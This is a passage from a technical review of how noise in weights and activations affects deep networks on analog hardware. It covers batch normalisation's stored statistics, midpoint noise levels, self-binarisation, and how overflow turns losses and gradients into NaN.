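Orvieto and colleagues' remedy is to pick one of the $M$ layers at random at each step and add noise of level $\sigma\sqrt{M}$ to that layer alone. The average penalty is the same as before, but noise from different layers is never multiplied together. By the growth formula, ten layers of width 1,024 at $\sigma = 0.1$ then multiply the mean square by $1 + 10 \times 5.12 \approx 52$, instead of by 74 million.

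Orvieto and colleagues tested this on several networks. A linear network with 50 hidden units reached a low penalised loss with either layer-wise noise or noise in all layers. With 300 hidden units, only layer-wise noise brought the loss close to the minimum. On a subset of Fashion-MNIST, layer-wise noise improved the test accuracy of MLPs with 5,000 units per layer, but noise in all layers did not. The most realistic test used ResNet-18 with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gives about 94.4% accuracy. Layer-wise noise added 0.3 percentage points. Noise in all layers helped only when it was very small, and it reduced accuracy above $\sigma = 0.1$.

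These networks ran with clean weights when tested, so the gains come from better training. An analog chip cannot run with clean weights, because all its layers are noisy at once.

### When weight noise exceeds the weights' own spread

The growth formula predicts that trouble starts when $\rho$ is around 1. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) give some evidence for this from very small networks in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained MLPs with a single hidden layer of 64 units to tell two classes apart, so chance accuracy was 50%. On MNIST, the easy task was to separate 0 from 7 and the hard one was to separate 7 from 9, based on how similar the digits look. They then added uniform noise on $[-a, a]$ to every weight, without retraining, and repeated the experiment for 100 random starts.

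The networks for the easy task withstood clearly more noise than those for the hard task. As with pixel noise, changing a predicted label takes more noise when the decision boundary is far away. The noise level a network tolerates on one task is therefore weak evidence of what the same design would tolerate on a harder one.

Jankowski and colleagues also tested "signed" versions of the networks, in which they replaced every weight with +1 or −1 after adding the noise. In discussing these versions, they report accuracy near random once the noise level is well above the standard deviation of the weights. This happens because noise much larger than a weight determines its sign, and a signed network keeps only the signs of its weights.

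More surprisingly, moderate noise improved the accuracy of the signed networks, whose weights are rounded to ±1. Rounding gives a tiny weight the same influence as a large one, even though its sign may be an accident of training. Flipping the signs of the smallest weights also raised accuracy, so the gain seems to come from scrambling these signs. This result is no reason to expect noise to help a network with unrounded weights.

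The same experiments support the doubt about random weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns of decreasing strength, called singular components. For the easy MNIST task, keeping only the two strongest components was enough for high accuracy. Noise spreads over all the components, so a signal concentrated in two of them stands out.

### Why stored batch statistics stop fitting

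Batch normalisation seems to be the natural cure for activations that grow from layer to layer. During training, it takes each unit's weighted sum $a$ (in a CNN, each channel's) and computes the mean and variance over the current batch. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$. At test time there may be only one picture, so the layer uses averages $m$ and $v$ stored during training:

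$$y = \gamma\,\frac{a - m}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With $m$ and $v$ fixed, this is a fixed multiplication and a fixed addition. It no longer responds to the size of the activations, so it can't stop noise from compounding.

Suppose noise $\delta$ of level $\sigma$ changes a unit's weights from $w$ to $w + \delta$, and the incoming activations have mean $\bar{x}$ over many pictures. The unit's average sum moves by $\delta \cdot \bar{x}$, typically about $\sigma\|\bar{x}\|$. After ReLU no activation is negative, so $\bar{x}$ is usually far from zero. The move is the same for every picture, which favours the same classes each time. The variance of the sum over pictures changes too, on average to

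$$v' = v + \sigma^2 T,$$

where $T$ is the total variance of the incoming activations. The layer still divides by the old $\sqrt{v}$, so its output has variance $\gamma^2(1 + \sigma^2T/v)$ instead of $\gamma^2$, and the next layer receives inputs unlike any it met in training.

For random weights, $v$ is about $\sigma_w^2T$, and noise multiplies the variance by $1 + \rho^2$, an increase of only 1% at a relative noise level of 10%. A trained unit can be much more vulnerable, because it may respond to a rare pattern and have weights that cancel most of the ordinary variation in its inputs. If its $v$ is only a hundredth of $\sigma_w^2T$, the same 10% noise doubles its variance. Without normalisation, such a unit would have a small output and do little harm, but batch normalisation divides the output by the small $\sqrt{v}$, which amplifies the noise along with the signal.

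Noise in the pixels has a similar effect on the first layer. It doesn't change the mean if it has mean zero and isn't clipped, but it raises the variance from $v$ to $v + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$. The effect is largest for kernels that detect edges, because their sums vary little on smooth images.

Recomputing $m$ and $v$ on noisy data would correct both the shift and the scale, but it would not remove the noise. The unit whose variance doubled would again have the right variance, but half of that variance would come from noise. The correction also needs a batch of pictures that pass through the same noise. Layer normalisation, common in transformers, computes its mean and variance from the activations of a single picture, so it has no stored mean or variance to go out of date. It also limits growth at test time as well as in training.

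### ResNet and VGG with and without batch normalisation

The largest reported differences come from Fagbohungbe and Qian (2022), in *Effect of Batch Normalization on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models*. They trained several CNNs on clean CIFAR images, once with batch normalisation (BN) after every layer and once with none, or with the least that still allowed them to train. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights of every layer, at a fixed percentage of the spread of that layer's weights ($\rho$ in the notation above). The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without BN. ResNets have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, while VGG-16 is a plain stack of layers.

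| Relative noise ρ | ResNet-20, BN | ResNet-20, no BN | ResNet-56, BN | ResNet-56, no BN | VGG-16, BN | VGG-16, little BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 92.7% | 87.8% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| 1% | 91.5% | 89.6% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 10.0% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 87.2% | 88.5% | 31.8% | 86.7% | 10.0% | 92.3% |
| 20% | 66.2% | 84.9% | 22.0% | 82.9% | 10.0% | 89.8% |
| 40% | 13.8% | 61.4% | 11.1% | 61.8% | 10.0% | 76.2% |

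Batch normalisation raised the ResNets' accuracy by 2.5 to 5 percentage points with clean weights, but could lower it by far more under noise. Greater depth increased the accuracy lost to noise only in the networks with batch normalisation. At 10% noise, going from 20 to 56 layers lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 31.8% with batch normalisation, and from 88.5% to 86.7% without it.

The networks without batch normalisation also did better than the random-weight formula suggests. At 40% noise, the formula predicts that the clean weights account for 9% of the variance after 16 layers, yet VGG-16 still classified 76% of the pictures correctly. The comparison is rough because VGG-16 contained a few normalisation layers.

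The results on CIFAR-100 are less one-sided. None of the networks would train there without some batch normalisation, so the comparison is between networks with the full set of normalisation layers and networks with only a few. At 10% noise, ResNet-20 was slightly more accurate with the full set (55.6% against 54.8%), but ResNet-56 was far less accurate with it (3.3% against 53.5%). VGG-16 with few normalisation layers was unharmed at 1% noise, but its accuracy dropped to 1.00% at 10% noise.

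Fagbohungbe and Qian explain the damage by what happens in training. Each update uses a small batch, so its gradient differs at random from the gradient over the whole training set. The mean squared size of this random part of a step is at most

$$\frac{\eta^2}{B}\,C, \qquad C = \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla L_i - \nabla L\|^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $B$ the number of pictures in the batch, $L_i$ the loss on a single picture and $L$ the average loss. Their argument is that batch normalisation makes gradients smaller and so reduces $C$. Training then involves less noise, and the finished network has had less practice in withstanding it.

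They never measured $C$, and there are reasons to doubt the argument. Batch normalisation also allows a higher learning rate, which is squared in the formula and has the opposite effect. They also trained these networks with Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. If batch normalisation made all gradients ten times smaller, Adam would take almost the same steps.

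Fagbohungbe and Qian ran a better test in a second study, *Impact of L1 Batch Normalization on Analog Noise Resistant Property* (2022). They replaced the standard deviation in batch normalisation with other measures of spread. The L1 variant uses the average absolute distance from the mean, and the TopK variant uses the average of the ten largest distances. For each network, they measured the share of its noise-free accuracy that it kept, averaged over six noise levels from 1% to 20%.

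| Network and dataset | Standard BN | L1 | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 43.1% | 89.6% | 77.7% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 16.7% | 95.0% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 69.2% | 69.8% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 11.3% | 84.0% | 81.5% |

On clean weights the three variants were within about two points of each other, so the gain in robustness came with almost no loss of accuracy. The proposed explanation is again gradient noise. L1 and TopK supposedly divide by a smaller number, which makes gradients larger and training noisier. But TopK divides by a larger number than standard batch normalisation does. The ten largest distances from the mean among 128 Gaussian numbers average about twice the standard deviation, and among 100,000 numbers, a realistic count for a convolutional layer, about four times. By the proposed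 explanation, TopK should have made the networks more fragile than standard batch normalisation, but it made them much more robust.

The L1 result is also puzzling. For Gaussian activations, the average absolute distance from the mean is always 0.80 times the standard deviation. The learned scale $\gamma$ can absorb this constant factor, so the L1 and standard layers can compute the same function. Such a small change is unlikely to explain why the network keeps 95% of its accuracy instead of 17%.

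The results for VGG-16 suggest a more mundane cause. Noise of 1% adds 0.01% to the variance per layer, or 0.16% over 16 layers, which is too little to obscure the image. Yet accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, was exactly 10.00% on CIFAR-10 and exactly 1.00% on CIFAR-100 at every noise level. A network gets these scores if it gives the same answer for every image, or if its logits are all NaN. Fagbohungbe and Qian describe adding noise to all the weights of every layer, and Keras, which they used, includes the stored mean and variance in a batch normalisation layer's weights. If they added noise to those too, a variance close to zero could have become negative, and its square root would be NaN. Units with a very small $v$ could also produce a constant answer without any NaN.

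Neither possibility is proven. Checking the logits for NaN would settle one, and recomputing the stored statistics after adding the noise would test the other. Until someone runs these checks, the tables are good evidence that networks with standard batch normalisation can break when their stored numbers are slightly disturbed, but weak evidence that noise in the ordinary weights is the cause.

### Walking Noise and the midpoint noise level

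Activation noise has been studied more systematically. In *Walking Noise*, Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) ran more than 490,000 experiments with small networks on four image datasets and one of spoken commands. After each layer, they placed a module that can add Gaussian noise to the activations in the forward pass, but not in backpropagation. They switched on either all modules at the same level ("global" noise) or only one, changing which one between experiments. The method is named after the way the noise moves through the network.

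As the noise level rises, accuracy usually stays flat, drops and levels off at chance. They fit this with a logistic curve,

$$F(\sigma) = a_{\min} + \frac{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}{1 + e^{(\sigma - \mu)/s}},$$

in which $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest accuracy and $s$ describes how gradual the drop is. At $\sigma = \mu$ the exponential equals 1, and accuracy is exactly halfway down. This $\mu$ is the midpoint noise level. The fit gives more weight to points that vary little between training runs, and it also yields a margin of error for $\mu$.

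A network that starts at 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10 still has 40% accuracy at the midpoint $\mu$, four times chance. Accuracy completes 95% of its drop to chance only at about $\mu + 3s$, so two networks with the same $\mu$ but different $s$ can reach chance at quite different noise levels.

The next table lists $\mu$ for global additive noise. The MLP has three layers of 64 units, LeNet-5 is a small CNN, and SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The "test only" columns show networks trained without noise, while the other columns show networks trained and tested with the same level of noise. $\sigma$ is in the same units as the activations, so these values are not comparable with pixel noise.

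| Network and dataset | Test only, BN | Test only, no BN | Training too, BN | Training too, no BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.35 | 0.47 | 1.57 | 1.69 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.24 | 0.61 | 1.61 | 1.34 |
| MLP, SVHN | 0.23 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 1.94 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| MLP, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 1.63 | 2.11 | 2.89 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 1.62 |

When noise was added only at test time, every network was more fragile with batch normalisation, and the MLP on CIFAR-10 was five times as fragile. Much of that gap probably comes from the scale of the activations. Batch normalisation keeps their spread at about 1, while a network without it can have larger activations, so the same noise is smaller relative to them.

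Borras and colleagues also tested multiplicative noise, where each activation is multiplied by a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise grows in proportion to the activation, so the scale of the activations doesn't affect the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the MLP's midpoint was 0.30 with batch normalisation and 0.37 without. The midpoint was again lower with batch normalisation, as it was for every network they tested, but the difference shrank from fivefold to about a fifth. Larger activations may not be possible on a real chip, because its signals have a limited range.

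Training with the noise raised every midpoint in the table, by factors from 1.4 to 11. Batch normalisation was also no longer clearly harmful. The MLP still did better without it on all the picture datasets, but LeNet-5 did better with it, for instance with a midpoint of 1.95 against 1.62 on CIFAR-10. One reason may be that batch normalisation then collects its stored statistics from noisy activations, so they match the activations at test time.

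Depth alone doesn't determine how much noise larger CNNs tolerate. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, reports midpoints on CIFAR-10 of 0.15 for VGG-11, with noise at 27 places, and 0.49 for ResNet-18, with noise at 33. Klein attributes the difference to ResNet-18's skip connections, which carry a signal past a noisy block. After training with noise, both networks had midpoints close to 3.

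### Where the noise hurts, and why weights grow

When only one layer of LeNet-5 had noise, the first and last layers were generally the most sensitive. In networks with batch normalisation that had trained under noise, the midpoint was much higher when the noise came directly after a convolution or dense layer than when it came after a layer without weights.

Suppose training multiplies all weights of a layer by $c$, and noise $n$ is added between that layer and its batch normalisation. The sum becomes $cWx + n = c\,(Wx + n/c)$. Batch normalisation cancels the common factor $c$ and leaves $Wx + n/c$, so the noise shrinks by a factor of $c$ while the clean signal stays the same. Noise added after the normalisation does not shrink relative to the signal, because the activations are back to their usual size. The learned scale $\gamma$ could enlarge them again, but the measured midpoints stayed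 on a plateau.

To check this, Borras and colleagues trained more copies of LeNet-5 with weights restricted to the range from −1 to 1. With batch normalisation, the unrestricted weights were on average 51 times as large as the restricted ones in the first convolution, and 13 to 30 times as large in the other layers. Restricting the weights also lowered the midpoints. Without batch normalisation, the ratios were between 0.6 and 1.7, and the restriction made almost no difference. A ReLU network without normalisation could also enlarge one layer's weights, but it would have to shrink the next layer's weights by the same factor to keep its logits unchanged, and training apparently rarely leads to this.

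Larger weights only partly protect a network with batch normalisation against global noise, because this noise enters both in the weights and after the normalisation. Klein, a co-author of the original study, later wrote that batch normalisation counteracts the growth of weights and so blocks this defence. This is right for noise that enters after the normalisation, but the measured ratios show the opposite for the weights themselves.

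On hardware that can repeat a calculation, knowing which layers are weak helps decide which to run more often. Averaging $N$ runs of a layer reduces noise that changes between runs by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, but it does not reduce errors in the stored weights. Borras and colleagues compared running every layer twice with dividing about the same total number of runs among layers in proportion to $1/\mu$. They set the global noise to the network's midpoint and did not retrain. Dividing the runs this way raised the accuracy of the MNIST MLP without batch normalisation from 68.2% to 87.1%, with the extra runs going mostly to layers near the input. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of LeNet-5 without batch normalisation from 57.2% to 62.4%.

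### Multiplicative noise and two-valued activations

Borras and colleagues applied multiplicative noise of level $10^{10}$ to single layers of networks with batch normalisation, during both training and testing. For some layers, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by no more than 10 percentage points. They had expected little robustness, because multiplicative noise grows with the weights, so larger weights do not help.

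The networks had learned to use zero as a signal. Multiplying by the random noise leaves zero unchanged but turns any other activation into a huge number of random sign. After the noisy layer, the activations formed one cluster at zero and another with magnitudes just below the noise level. The next batch normalisation divides the activations by the batch's enormous standard deviation, which returns the second cluster to ordinary values. Later layers can then treat a unit as "off" or "on" and ignore its exact value. They can also ignore its random sign, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$. Occasionally the random factor is small and an "on" unit looks "off", so the network has to spread the signal over several units.

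Borras and colleagues call this self-binarisation. To test it, they set every activation in the cluster around zero to exactly zero and every other activation to the average of its cluster. Accuracy hardly changed, so the network was not relying on exact values.

The defence needs batch normalisation after the noisy layer to restore the scale. When the noise hit the last two or three layers, no batch normalisation followed, and accuracy fell to chance. Global multiplicative noise always hits those layers, and its midpoints were below 1 even after training with noise. For CIFAR-10 they lay between 0.63 and 0.66, with or without batch normalisation. Without batch normalisation, accuracy under noise in one layer of LeNet-5 fell in two steps, first to a plateau and then to chance. A single logistic curve can't describe that, so the fit used two, one stacked on the other. The plateau may mark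 noise levels at which an on-off code still works in the network.

Real chips have both kinds of noise, and their order affects accuracy. If the multiplicative noise comes first, an "off" unit ends up at about $\sigma_{\text{add}}$ and an "on" unit with activation $a$ at about $a\,\sigma_{\text{mul}}$. The two remain distinct as long as the "on" value is clearly larger. In a test on one convolution in LeNet-5, accuracy withstood additive noise up to about ten times the multiplicative level. If the additive noise comes first, it moves the "off" units away from zero, and the multiplicative noise then amplifies them like all the others. In that order, accuracy dropped to chance when both kinds were strong.

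### Normality normalisation

Eftekhari and Papyan (2025), in *On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations*, based the design of a normalisation layer on a theorem about a signal with added noise. If the signal and the noise each have a fixed variance, a Gaussian signal preserves the most information and Gaussian noise destroys the most. They conclude that activations should be as close to Gaussian as possible and that training should add Gaussian noise to them.

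Their layer, normality normalisation, first subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation as usual. It then bends the resulting values $h$ with a power function,

$$\psi(h) = \frac{(1+h)^{\lambda} - 1}{\lambda} \ \text{ for } h \ge 0, \qquad \psi(h) = -\frac{(1-h)^{2-\lambda} - 1}{2-\lambda} \ \text{ for } h < 0,$$

with logarithms in place of the two cases that would divide by zero. For $\lambda = 1$ nothing changes. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the value 3 becomes 2 and −3 becomes about −4.7, which straightens out a distribution with a long tail on the positive side. The layer estimates the best $\lambda$ for each batch from a formula, so there is nothing extra to learn. During training it then adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the average absolute spread of each channel, and finally it applies the usual $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

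This noise is proportional to the spread, so a network can't reduce its effect by growing its weights, the way LeNet-5 did in *Walking Noise*. The same is true of multiplicative noise. Unlike multiplicative noise, though, this noise is equally strong for every activation in a channel, so a zero doesn't stay zero and the on-off code offers no special protection.

On clean pictures, the layer gave higher accuracy than the ordinary kind in nearly every comparison. ResNet-18 improved from 88.9% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.0% to 65.8% on CIFAR-100, both without the usual random cropping and flipping of training pictures. A vision transformer improved from 71.5% to 75.3% on ImageNet when Eftekhari and Papyan added the same steps to its layer normalisation. The power function and the training noise each contributed to the gains. The layer takes longer to run, especially in training.

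They also report that the trained networks are more robust to random noise at test time. Training with noise should have that effect by itself, so this doesn't yet show that Gaussian activations are responsible. When combined with batch normalisation, the layer also stores its mean, variance and $\lambda$ from training, so it can have the same mismatch as ordinary batch normalisation if the noise at test time is different.

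The theorem covers additive noise of fixed strength and concerns information, which is only loosely related to correct labels. Under strong multiplicative noise, the networks of Borras and colleagues developed activations with two separate values, a distribution far from Gaussian. The distribution of activations that best resists noise therefore depends on how the noise enters the calculation.

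## How the loss and gradients become NaN

When weight noise compounds from layer to layer, the predicted label becomes worthless after a few layers. The activations keep growing, and in a deep enough network they become too large for the computer to store. This overflow can produce NaN, but a badly written softmax or loss can produce it much sooner.

### From overflow to infinity to NaN

Every floating-point format has a largest finite value, and a result beyond it becomes infinity. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) lists the limits of the common formats.

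| Format | Largest finite value | Smallest positive value | Largest $z$ with finite $e^z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 65,504 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 11.09 |
| bfloat16 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 88.7 |
| float32 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 88.7 |

Infinity is still a usable value. ReLU turns −∞ into 0, and any finite number divided by ∞ gives 0. Four operations on such values give NaN:

$$\infty - \infty, \qquad \frac{\infty}{\infty}, \qquad 0 \times \infty, \qquad \frac{0}{0}.$$

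If one activation in an MLP overflows to +∞, nearly every unit two layers later becomes NaN. Each unit in the next layer multiplies the +∞ by a positive or negative weight and gets +∞ or −∞. ReLU sets the −∞ values to 0 and leaves roughly half the units at +∞. In the layer after that, nearly every unit multiplies these infinities by weights of both signs and adds +∞ to −∞, which gives NaN.

### The depth at which activations overflow

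Noise of level $\sigma$ on every weight multiplies the typical (root-mean-square) activation by $\sqrt{1 + n\sigma^2/2}$ per layer, according to the growth formula for random weights. For $n = 1024$, this factor is 2.47 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 22.6 at $\sigma = 1$. The table shows the first layer at which each event occurs if the typical activation starts at 1.

| σ | Clean share below 1% | $e^z$ overflows in float32 | Activations overflow float16 | Activations overflow float32 |
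|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93 | 180 | 445 | 3,554 |
| 0.03 | 13 | 24 | 59 | 469 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 98 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 29 |

The clean share is the part of the signal's variance that has passed only through clean weights. At every noise level, apart from rounding to whole layers, activations overflow float16 at about 5 times the depth at which the clean share reaches 1%, and float32 at about 39 times that depth. As depth increases, a network therefore loses its accuracy long before its activations become infinite. A three-layer MLP keeps finite activations in either format even at $\sigma = 1$.

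The first infinity appears slightly earlier than in the table, because the largest of 1,024 weighted sums is usually more than four times the typical activation. At $\sigma = 0.1$, float16 therefore overflows at about layer 11. Normalisation between the layers stops the growth if it uses the current activations.

### Softmax and the logarithm of zero

The third column of the table matters if the code computes softmax directly from its textbook formula. With logits of 100, 20 and 0, the first exponential overflows float32 to infinity, so the sum is infinite too. The first probability is then ∞/∞, which is NaN, and the other two are 0. The loss is NaN if the first class is correct and infinite if it isn't. If all the logits are below about −104, every exponential rounds to zero and every probability is 0/0, which is also NaN.

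Hanada's remedy of subtracting the largest logit, $a = \max_k z_k$, prevents both problems. The cross-entropy loss then becomes

$$L = a + \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k - a} - z_y.$$

The largest exponent is now 0, so the sum lies between 1 and $K$. In the example, the loss is 100 if the third class is correct. Blanchard and colleagues analyzed the rounding errors and found the shifted formulas about as accurate as the plain ones. The shift requires finite logits, because if one is infinite, it computes ∞ − ∞, which is NaN.

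A stable softmax can still lead to NaN if the logarithm is computed separately. When the largest logit exceeds another by more than about 104 in float32, or about 17 in float16, the other class's probability rounds to zero and its logarithm is −∞. In *debug mnist*, an example script for TensorFlow's debugger, the loss multiplies each log-probability by a label that is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. On the fourth run, the logarithm of a zero probability gives an infinity, and multiplying that by a zero label gives NaN. This can happen even when the network's prediction is correct, because a confident prediction can give the wrong classes, whose labels are zero, a probability of zero.

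The tiny constant $\epsilon$ that some programs add inside the logarithm also changes the gradient. The slope for the correct logit becomes

$$-\frac{p_y(1-p_y)}{p_y+\epsilon},$$

which is almost zero when $p_y$ is far below $\epsilon$, so the network learns almost nothing from its worst mistakes. With the loss in the shifted form, the slope stays close to −1 for the same pictures. In float16 a constant of 10⁻⁸ also rounds to zero and gives no protection at all.

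### Division by a small or infinite variance

Batch normalisation divides by $\sqrt{v + \epsilon}$, where $v$ is the variance of a unit's values across the batch. If the unit has the same value for every picture, $v$ is zero, and with the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ the layer multiplies by about 316. This is safe for one layer, but several such layers in a row can produce very large gradients.

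Variances can also overflow before activations do. In float16, the squared deviation of a value 256 away from the mean is 65,536, just above the limit, so the variance can be infinite even when every activation is finite. Normalizing then divides by infinity and gives 0, so the layer outputs its learned shift $\beta$ for every picture and accuracy falls to chance without any NaN. Narang, Diamos and colleagues avoid this in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) by computing batch statistics in float32 even when the activations are in float16.

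In float32, squaring an activation overflows only if its magnitude exceeds about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so batch normalisation could still rescale the activations when Borras and colleagues applied multiplicative noise of level 10¹⁰. In float16, most of those activations would have become infinite before they reached the normalisation step.

### How one NaN reaches every weight

If a picture's logits are NaN, its loss is NaN, and so is the gradient of that loss with respect to every logit. Each weight's gradient sums over the pictures in the batch, so one such picture in a batch of 128 makes every weight gradient in the last layer NaN. In earlier layers, the weight gradients become NaN for every unit that was active on that picture. The next update then makes all those weights NaN.

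An overflow in the backward pass may start more modestly, with a single bad entry in the gradient. Clipping by global norm, a standard defence against large gradients, then makes matters worse. It rescales the whole gradient $g$ to a maximum length $c$:

$$g \leftarrow g \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right), \qquad \|g\| = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}.$$

| Gradient before clipping | Norm | Factor | Gradient after clipping |
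|---|---|---|---|
| Large but finite | finite | $c/\lVert g\rVert$ | Length $c$, as intended |
| Finite, but a square overflows | ∞ | 0 | All zeros |
| One infinite entry | ∞ | 0 | That entry NaN, the rest zero |
| One NaN entry | NaN | NaN | All NaN |

The last row assumes that the minimum function returns NaN if either input is NaN. Some programming languages' minimum functions don't, but with one that does, a single NaN anywhere in the gradient turns every weight into NaN in one step. Limiting each gradient entry separately to the range from $-c$ to $c$ would turn positive infinity into $c$, but a NaN would normally remain.

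NaNs also persist in optimisers that store information about past gradients. Adam keeps a running average of each gradient and of its square, and once an average is NaN, it stays NaN, because 0.9 × NaN is still NaN. A user who restores the weights from an earlier copy therefore has to restore or reset these averages too.

### Exploding gradients

Gradients grow with depth for the same reason that activations do. In the random-weight model, the slopes on their way back through a noisy layer also grow by $\sqrt{1 + n\sigma^2/2}$. The gradient for a weight in layer $l$ of $L$ combines an activation that has passed through $l-1$ layers with a slope that has passed back through $L-l$. It is therefore larger than without noise by a factor of

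$$\left(1 + \frac{n\sigma^2}{2}\right)^{(L-1)/2}$$

whichever layer it belongs to. For ten layers with $n = 1024$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, this is about 3,500. All the activations are still far below the limit even of float16, but an update at the old learning rate would change the weights 3,500 times as much as before.

That can start runaway growth in the weights. If all the weights in a ten-layer ReLU network grow by a factor $s$, the gradients grow by about $s^9$. Suppose, as a worst case, that every update enlarges the weights, the first by 1%. Once the weights have doubled, the next two updates take $s$ from 2 to 7 and then to about 470,000, and the third takes it past the largest float32 number. A loss curve can therefore look normal until a few steps before the first NaN. Adam slows this growth by rescaling the gradients.

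Large gradients can also stop a network from learning while every number stays finite. Philipp, Song and Carbonell (2017), in *The exploding gradient problem demystified*, point out that the raw size of a gradient is a poor warning sign, because rescaling the layers can make it grow at any rate without changing what the network learns. They measure relative sensitivity instead:

$$\mathrm{GSC} = \frac{\|J\|\,\|f_k\|}{\|f_l\|}.$$

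Here $f_k$ and $f_l$ are the outputs of an earlier and a later layer, and $\|J\|$ is the typical factor by which a small random change in $f_k$ has grown by the time it reaches $f_l$. With a gradient scale coefficient (GSC) of 50, a random change of 0.1% in the earlier layer's output changes the later one's by about 5%. By the paper's definition, gradients explode when the GSC grows exponentially with the number of layers between the two.

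In tests on untrained MLPs with 50 layers of 100 units, gradients didn't explode with plain ReLU, but they did with batch normalisation before each ReLU, even though the normalisation keeps the activations at a steady size. Batch normalisation also adds noise, because the mean and standard deviation estimated from $b$ pictures have a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{b}$. This causes a relative error in the loss of about $\mathrm{GSC}/\sqrt{b}$, where GSC is the gradient scale coefficient. With batches of 1,000 pictures, a GSC above 32 makes the error larger than the loss itself.

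On CIFAR-10, this network's training error stayed above 89% with batches of 1,000, against 90% for random guessing. Philipp and colleagues had to train it on the full dataset at every step. This is consistent with their explanation, but full-dataset training also removes the randomness of batch gradients. They could have separated the two effects by computing the normalisation statistics over the full dataset and the gradients over small batches. A plain 50-layer MLP is also an unusual design, and they find much smaller gradients in networks with skip connections.

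### Pixel noise at test time and noise in training

Noise on test pictures rarely causes NaN because it enlarges the input too little to cause an overflow. If the values in a CIFAR-10 picture have a root mean square of 0.5, noise of level 1 raises it to about 1.1. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input only doubles every activation. Noise can have a stronger effect on units that respond to fine detail, but an activation of 10 would have to grow 6,500-fold to overflow float16 and 3 × 10³⁷-fold to overflow float32. If an overflow occurs at test time, it corrupts the prediction for that picture but doesn't change the weights.

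During training, the weights can grow and a single NaN can become permanent. But published reports of noise causing NaN are scarce, and studies of noisy training mostly report accuracy. Borras and colleagues, for example, never mention NaN. Orvieto and colleagues report a "variance explosion", but the term refers to their width-dependent penalty, which stays finite.

The clearest first-hand account is *OpenAI blog4* (Slama, 2020), which describes a classifier for recordings from electrodes in the brain. Two files from one person contained a 60-hertz hum from the power supply that was much stronger than the signal, probably because the electrodes had come loose. The activations exploded and most of the predictions were NaN. Normalising the input removed the NaNs, but Slama warns that a few enormous values then squeeze the useful variation into a tiny range, so it is better to remove those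 values first. Because the hum was regular and, unlike pixels, these inputs had no upper limit, the case is evidence about unbounded inputs more than about random noise in images.

### NaN that looks like chance accuracy

Slama's broken network scored over 90% because 92.4% of the examples belonged to one class and the program apparently treated NaN as a prediction of that class. If a network's logits are all NaN, its score on a balanced test set depends on how the software picks the largest of several NaN values.

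When a picture's logits are all NaN, NumPy and PyTorch both give it class 0. In an example from NumPy's documentation, argmax is applied to the values NaN, 4, 2 and 3 and returns position 0, where the NaN is. PyTorch's documentation states that *torch.argmax* returns the first position in a tie, but this doesn't establish what happens with NaN, which is not equal even to itself. In Gemfury's copy of the PyTorch 2.0.1 source file *SharedReduceOps.h*, the comparison ranks NaN above every number and prefers the lower position between two NaNs.

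When only the largest logit's exponential overflows in an unprotected softmax, only that logit's class gets a NaN probability. Argmax treats NaN as the maximum, so it picks that class, and accuracy is the same as with a correct softmax, although the loss may be NaN.

A TensorFlow debugging guide shows a program whose test accuracy is 0.216 at first and 0.098 at every later step listed. The guide describes this as near chance and gives NaN or infinity as the suspected cause. A network that always answered "0" would score 0.098, since 980 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits are zeros, but one that always answered "4" would get 982 correct, which also rounds to 0.098.

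Repeated runs give stronger evidence. The accuracy of networks that guess at random varies by about 0.3 percentage points from run to run, and networks with finite logits that get stuck on one answer should get stuck on different digits across runs. Five runs that all score exactly 9.80% are therefore hard to explain without NaN or some other fault that always selects class 0. On CIFAR-10, accuracy can't show which class was selected, because any constant answer scores exactly 10.00%.

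The accuracy of a network that outputs only NaN depends on the function used to pick the class. JAX's nanargmax, which ignores NaN, returns −1 when every value in the row is NaN. No class has that index, so the network would score 0%. NumPy's nanargmax raises an error instead, which is more useful than a score.

### Loss scaling, skipped steps and checks

The simplest precaution, which *debug mnist* recommends, is a built-in loss function that takes logits and applies the shifted formula internally. Training in float16 needs more care because large values overflow and small ones round to zero. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), every first-layer gradient rounds to zero. Loss scaling counters this by multiplying the loss by a factor $S$ before the backward pass, which also multiplies every gradient by $S$. It then divides the gradients by $S$ before the update.

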